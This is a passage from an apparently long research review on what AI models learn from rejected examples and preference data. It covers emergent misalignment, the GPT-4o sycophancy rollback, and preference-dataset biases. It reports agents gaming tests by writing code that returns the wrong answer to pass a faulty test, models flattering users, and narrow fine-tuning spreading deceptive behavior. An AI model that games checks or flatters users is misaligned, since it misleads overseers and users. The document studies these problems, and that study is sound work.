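One explanation is that the model treats the examples as evidence about who wrote them. Somebody who hides flaws in code may well be malicious elsewhere, but a teacher who shows the same flaws probably isn't. Another is that the changes that help the model write bad code also happen to affect other behavior. Nadaf's experiments support a version of the first. In a model with 14 billion parameters, he found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished reckless speakers from careful ones even before any harmful training. Blocking this pattern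 during training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size made no difference. However, blocking the original pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior, so the experiment didn't cleanly separate that behavior from the broader misalignment. Nadaf's runs with flawed code also failed to reproduce the benefit of the security-course framing.

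Other work supports the idea that characters models already know from text play a role. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that harmful fine-tuning strengthens features linked to deception, sarcasm and manipulation, and traced these features to web documents about villains. Training on the documents didn't reliably make models misaligned, but training on questions and answers made from the same content did. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used the model's internal activity before fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would draw bad answers afterward.

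A model can learn the narrow lesson if training penalizes changes in its other behavior. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a research update, describes models trained this way that gave bad medical advice but behaved normally elsewhere. The same team's later paper, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, found that the general solution was more stable and more efficient than the narrow one. This would help explain why ordinary training produces the broad trait when both solutions fit the examples.

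The effect is easier to produce than to interpret. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of good examples at first seemed to cure misaligned models almost immediately, but this turned out to be largely an artifact of response lengths in the training data. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly misalign and realign models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause of the broad effect as still contested.

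All these models learned by imitating bad examples, not from rejections. A rejection pushes a model away from a response without giving it a character to copy, so it may not generalize in the same way. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues studied something somewhat closer to rejection in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*. They trained models to stop refusing requests in particular areas, such as cybersecurity, and found that misbehavior could spread beyond those areas. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that rewarding beneficial traits, rather than giving models examples to imitate, improved behavior across many domains. But those rewards targeted broad traits from the start, so they don't show what a model learns from a verdict that could be narrow or broad.

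### When a model sees a rejected example

A model can also encounter a rejection in the text it reads, without any training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. Agents could pass that test only by cheating, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer, and the instructions forbade this. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In other conditions, agents could read a teammate's cheat in a shared record, with a label attached to it.

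Nearly every agent copied the cheat when it was labeled "accepted", and most still did when it was labeled "rejected". In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw those cheats cheated anyway.

The rejections came with no mention of the cheat. In most of the experiments, "rejected" meant only that the code had failed the visible tests, and every honest solution failed one of them. An agent could therefore take the label to mean that the code didn't work, rather than that it broke a rule. A line stating that an audit had reversed an acceptance and penalized the teammate also gave no reason, and it reduced cheating from 96% to 68%.

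Agents often cheated less when a message named the problem. When a cheat had no label, 54 of 84 agents cheated, but only 18 of 84 did after a teammate posted a warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule. The warning was much less effective once the record showed the cheat as accepted, and 82% of agents then cheated despite it. The message's location also mattered, since an honest agent's note in the shared record explaining why it had given up on the problem made almost no difference.

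Vaid didn't test a rejection that named the broken rule, so the experiments don't isolate the value of giving a reason. The agents also had a motive to ignore the label, because the cheat showed them how to pass a test that honest code couldn't pass. The result varied between models, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The agents' weights never changed, so the study shows how models interpret a rejection they read. They may learn something different if developers train them on it.

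### Which rules models tend to learn

The best-supported conclusion is that reward models use whatever predicts the verdicts, including features that didn't influence them. The planted-phrase experiment shows this directly, and the UltraFeedback experiment shows that the resulting errors can be almost undetectable in an ordinary test. But both experiments used constructed correlations, and the phrase was very easy to detect. They don't show whether a reward model would rely more on an easily detected cue or a harder one if both predicted the verdicts equally well.

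There is also good evidence that the starting model affects what is learned, at least where preference data provide little information, though the controlled training runs covered only small models and a few values. The evidence that models tend to learn a broad rule rather than a narrow one comes mainly from imitation training, and researchers still disagree about why this happens.

Larger models don't clearly choose better rules. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* found emergent misalignment in three model families and in models as small as half a billion parameters, so it doesn't require a large model. Christian and colleagues found that a difference in values, the contrast between "Love" and "Freedom", generally grew with the size of the Gemma and Llama models they compared. Neither result measures whether a larger model is more likely to find the real reason for a rejection.

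From the thousand pairs of bus summaries, the reward model would probably learn "be brief" more than "check dates", because length can be judged from the summary alone, while checking the year requires comparing the summary with the report. A strong model that already checks facts well might learn more about the dates. Testing the reward model on a few hundred pairs, each with a short summary that gets the year wrong and a long one that gets it right, would show which it had learned more before it was used to train another model.

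## Evidence from deployed assistants and real preference data

Some companies have described what happened when they trained assistants on verdicts from real users, and researchers have analyzed logged conversations and public preference datasets. This evidence is closer to the bus user's thumbs-down than evidence from a planted phrase is. But nobody controlled what varied, so several explanations usually fit each result.

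### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the problem, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including ones involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

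An example with invented numbers shows how that could happen. Suppose a flattering response scores 1 point lower than a plain one on the primary signal and 3 points higher on the signal from clicks. If clicks count for 10% of the total, the flattering response scores 0.6 points lower overall. If they count for 30%, it scores 0.2 points higher, and training starts to favor flattery. This could happen even if every thumbs-down marked a real fault, because the 3 points could come entirely from thumbs-up clicks on flattery.

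Misread rejections may have contributed as well. A user who clicks thumbs-down after the assistant corrects them may dislike the correction, its tone or its length, and a model could learn from such clicks to stop correcting people. OpenAI said that user feedback can sometimes favor more agreeable responses, but it didn't separate the effect of rejections from that of approvals, or the effect of clicks from that of the other changes in the update. Restoring the old version removed all the changes at once, so it showed only that something in the update was at fault, much as Foucault's result showed only that something in a group of assumptions was false.

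The tests before the launch didn't catch the problem, partly because they relied on similar verdicts. OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision.

### Whether people reward agreement

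If people generally preferred agreeable responses, the clicks would be a more likely cause. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked three public datasets for such a preference. A language model graded how far each response agreed with a claim the user had made and whether the claim deserved agreement.

| Dataset | Chosen response more agreeable | Equal | Chosen response less agreeable |
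|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (volunteer users) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

When the two responses differed in agreeableness, people chose the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Much of this preference was reasonable, since it was often strongest where the user was right. But on moral and interpersonal claims that the grader considered invalid, the more agreeable response led by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, and trailed by 2.3 in Community Alignment.

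These results weaken the simple explanation that models learn flattery because people reward it. However, Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even well-founded verdicts can teach a model to associate agreement with reward in general. This is another case of contrastive underdetermination, because if users are usually right, their approval fits both "agree when the user is right" and "agree".

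The same study also makes memory a more plausible contributor to flattery. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points, without further training. OpenAI had seen memory make flattery worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

### Which user signals Meta kept

In Meta's CharacterFlywheel project, which developed the company's chat characters, Nie and colleagues trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, react with a heart, thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or write a comment. They kept only the predictions of continuing and of a thumbs-up, and used them only to help select responses for further training. The main reward came from a model trained on the preferences of paid annotators.

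Meta chose those two signals because they performed consistently and, in a small study, both agreed closely with the main reward model. Meta doesn't describe a particular fault in the thumbs-down predictions, so its choice is only weak evidence that rejections are less useful than approvals, especially as it was trying to increase engagement, not accuracy.

Their reasons for not using any of these signals directly in reinforcement learning are more informative, because several are problems of credit assignment:

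- Users often don't react to an early clarifying question but click thumbs-up on the final answer. The prediction model then favors long answers over questions, although the question may have made the good answer possible.
- Users tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where "thank you" and "have a good night" are common, so pleasantries get credit for what came before them.
- The balance of positive and negative reactions differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model can predict reactions by recognizing the type of conversation without judging the response.
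- The prediction models relied too much on the user's mood in earlier turns.

A policy trained to maximize such predictions could learn to produce pleasantries and long answers. The team had also seen overoptimization in its twelfth model. The reward model for user traffic scored that version higher than its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons, while the one for internal traffic did so in only 43.7%. In a test on real users, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. The team now tries to keep such win rates below 65%. It calls the effective use of user signals in reinforcement learning an open research question.

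Another of its experiments shows how easily developers can blame the wrong component. The obvious explanation for the characters' growing use of emojis was that the reward model favored them. But when the team removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, the average number per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues conclude that the policy was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. That is plausible, but the reward model may also have favored a cheerful style that tends to come with emojis.

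### Learning from complaints in conversation

Many users express dissatisfaction in their next message instead of clicking a button. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* looked for such reactions in LMSYS and WildChat, two large collections of logged conversations. In 109 hand-labeled conversations, more than half of the later user messages contained feedback, most of it negative. Refusals made up less than 3% of responses whether or not users had complained, so they could explain few of the complaints. Some users praised a model for going along with a harmful request, so praise did not always indicate a good response.

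The researchers then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, in several ways. One method, KTO, used only the direction of each reaction. It made responses that users had praised more likely and responses they had complained about less likely. The other methods had GPT-4o-mini write new responses for the small models to imitate. These are the results with data from WildChat:

| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
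|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Direction of reactions only | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New responses, random conversations | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New responses where users had complained | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New responses that took the complaint into account | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

The second row is the closest to training on unexplained verdicts. It helped Mistral, which started much lower than Vicuna. It did little for Vicuna on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, and made it slightly worse on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests. With data from LMSYS, Vicuna didn't improve on MT-Bench and lost nearly 5 points on WildBench.

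Compared with training on new responses that ignored the complaint, training on responses that used its content raised both models' MT-Bench scores by about half a point but lowered their WildBench scores by 5 and 20 points. The researchers suggest that the drop on WildBench may be because its requests are usually clear and complete. A model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely. If the bus user had complained that the summary left out the recommendations, the new response would include them, and the model would learn to add recommendations for people who had asked only for a short summary.

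The method for finding complaints found only 36% of the feedback in the hand-labeled conversations, and 39% of what it flagged wasn't feedback. Some of the poor results may therefore come from mislabeled messages rather than the complaints themselves.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspect that the evaluation is at fault. They planted errors in good responses and asked two models to improve them, with different amounts of feedback. The percentages are the share of errors the models fixed:

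| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Telling each model only that something was wrong with its response gave about a third of the benefit of a full explanation. This is a useful estimate of the value of an unexplained rejection, but it is probably too high, because every response in the experiment contained an error, while a thumbs-down may have some other cause. The models were also revising a single response rather than learning from it.

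The researchers then looked at cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem. A stronger model, acting as judge, preferred Gemini's corrected version in just 55% of these cases when the errors were planted, and in 34% when the complaints came from real conversations. For the real conversations, though, the automatic check for whether a problem was fixed agreed only weakly with a human. GPT-4 scored both MT-Bench and WildBench, so it may have missed some real improvements. But this would explain the opposite results only if GPT-4 missed far more improvements on WildBench. This is possible, because judges did worse on problems they couldn't fix themselves, but nobody has tested whether it accounts for a drop of 20 points.

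### How chosen and rejected responses differ

Developers can also look for patterns in the verdicts before training on them. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) compared the chosen and rejected responses in HH-RLHF. Chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. Being chosen had a correlation of 0.017 with positive sentiment and −0.007 with polite phrases. Chosen and rejected responses were also about equally similar in meaning to the prompt.

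Length or tone could still cause many rejections despite these weak averages. If half of all users rejected long summaries for being long and the other half rejected short ones for being short, length would cause every rejection, but chosen and rejected summaries would have the same average length.

When Oprea and Bâra gave a reward model explicit measures of length, toxicity, refusal and similarity to the prompt, its accuracy rose from 72% to 83%. The gains from adding each feature alone total 16 points, more than the 11 points from adding all four, so the results don't establish their suggestion that the features matter mainly in combination. The 83% figure also needs to be replicated, because the best reward model in the planted-phrase experiment reached only 72.3% on the same dataset.

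Some verdicts may follow no pattern that a model can learn. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) found that another reward model trained on HH-RLHF scored the rejected response higher in 26% of the training pairs. In 8% of all pairs, the model ranked the responses correctly before training on these verdicts but incorrectly afterwards.

GPT-4 Turbo rated the same responses for helpfulness and harmlessness, and its ratings showed no difference in 73% of all pairs. Where the ratings did differ, they matched the human verdict in 86% of the pairs that the reward model had ranked correctly both before and after training, but in only 34% of the pairs it had ranked incorrectly both times. Revel and colleagues think that ambiguous pairs explain part of this lower agreement. People may have chosen almost at random between similar responses, or they may have had good reasons that neither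 model detected.

Meta's data support the idea that many verdicts are noisy. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair in a set. Training on the pairs where all three agreed raised a reward model's accuracy on other unanimous pairs from 66.8% to 70.9%, but its accuracy on verdicts from one randomly chosen annotator stayed at 59.0%. Training on a single random verdict per pair worked just as well as training on the unanimous pairs. The noise therefore seems to have largely averaged out in training, although it hid the improvement when the model was tested on single verdicts.

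### What predicts a rejection and what causes it

The studies so far measured features that researchers had chosen in advance. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, had a network find the features itself. The network, a sparse autoencoder, describes the difference between two responses with a few active features out of 32, and a language model then gives each feature a name. On average over seven datasets, these features achieved 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. The table shows how some of them changed a response's chance of winning, with length held constant:

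| Dataset | Feature | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |

A developer who mixes these datasets trains a model on conflicting preferences about refusals. The features that appear in preference data also depend on which responses people could choose between. Two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, gave people the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM offered them responses from 21 different models, which differed mostly in style and in whether they answered at all. Community Alignment had one model write four responses with diverse values, which differed more in content.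 Each dataset therefore covers the differences common in the other less well.

The table shows which responses tended to lose, but not why. Responses in LMArena usually come from different models, and stronger models may both give better answers and use more headings. People would then choose responses with headings more often even if they didn't care about headings. Similarly, travelers may have nothing against sustainability but reject a response that discusses it instead of answering their question. The features do bear some relation to the reasons people gave. In Community Alignment, 60.4% of annotators' explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

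The list can also omit a real cause. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, because the text representations they used are unlikely to capture whether a response is correct. If the wrong year had caused the rejection of the bus summary, this method would probably have attributed it to the compliment or the length instead.

The planted-phrase experiment showed that a reward model can rely on a feature that did not influence anyone's choice, so researchers can test what affects the model without knowing why people chose as they did. Revel and colleagues had a language model rewrite 1% of their pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning, and the reward model's agreement with the human verdicts fell from 74% to 71%. Movva and colleagues used the refusal feature to find harmful examples in LMArena and changed their labels. Reward models trained on the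 corrected data scored 37% better on a safety test and no worse overall. The reward model had learned an unsafe preference from the old labels, whatever the voters' reasons for rejecting the refusals.
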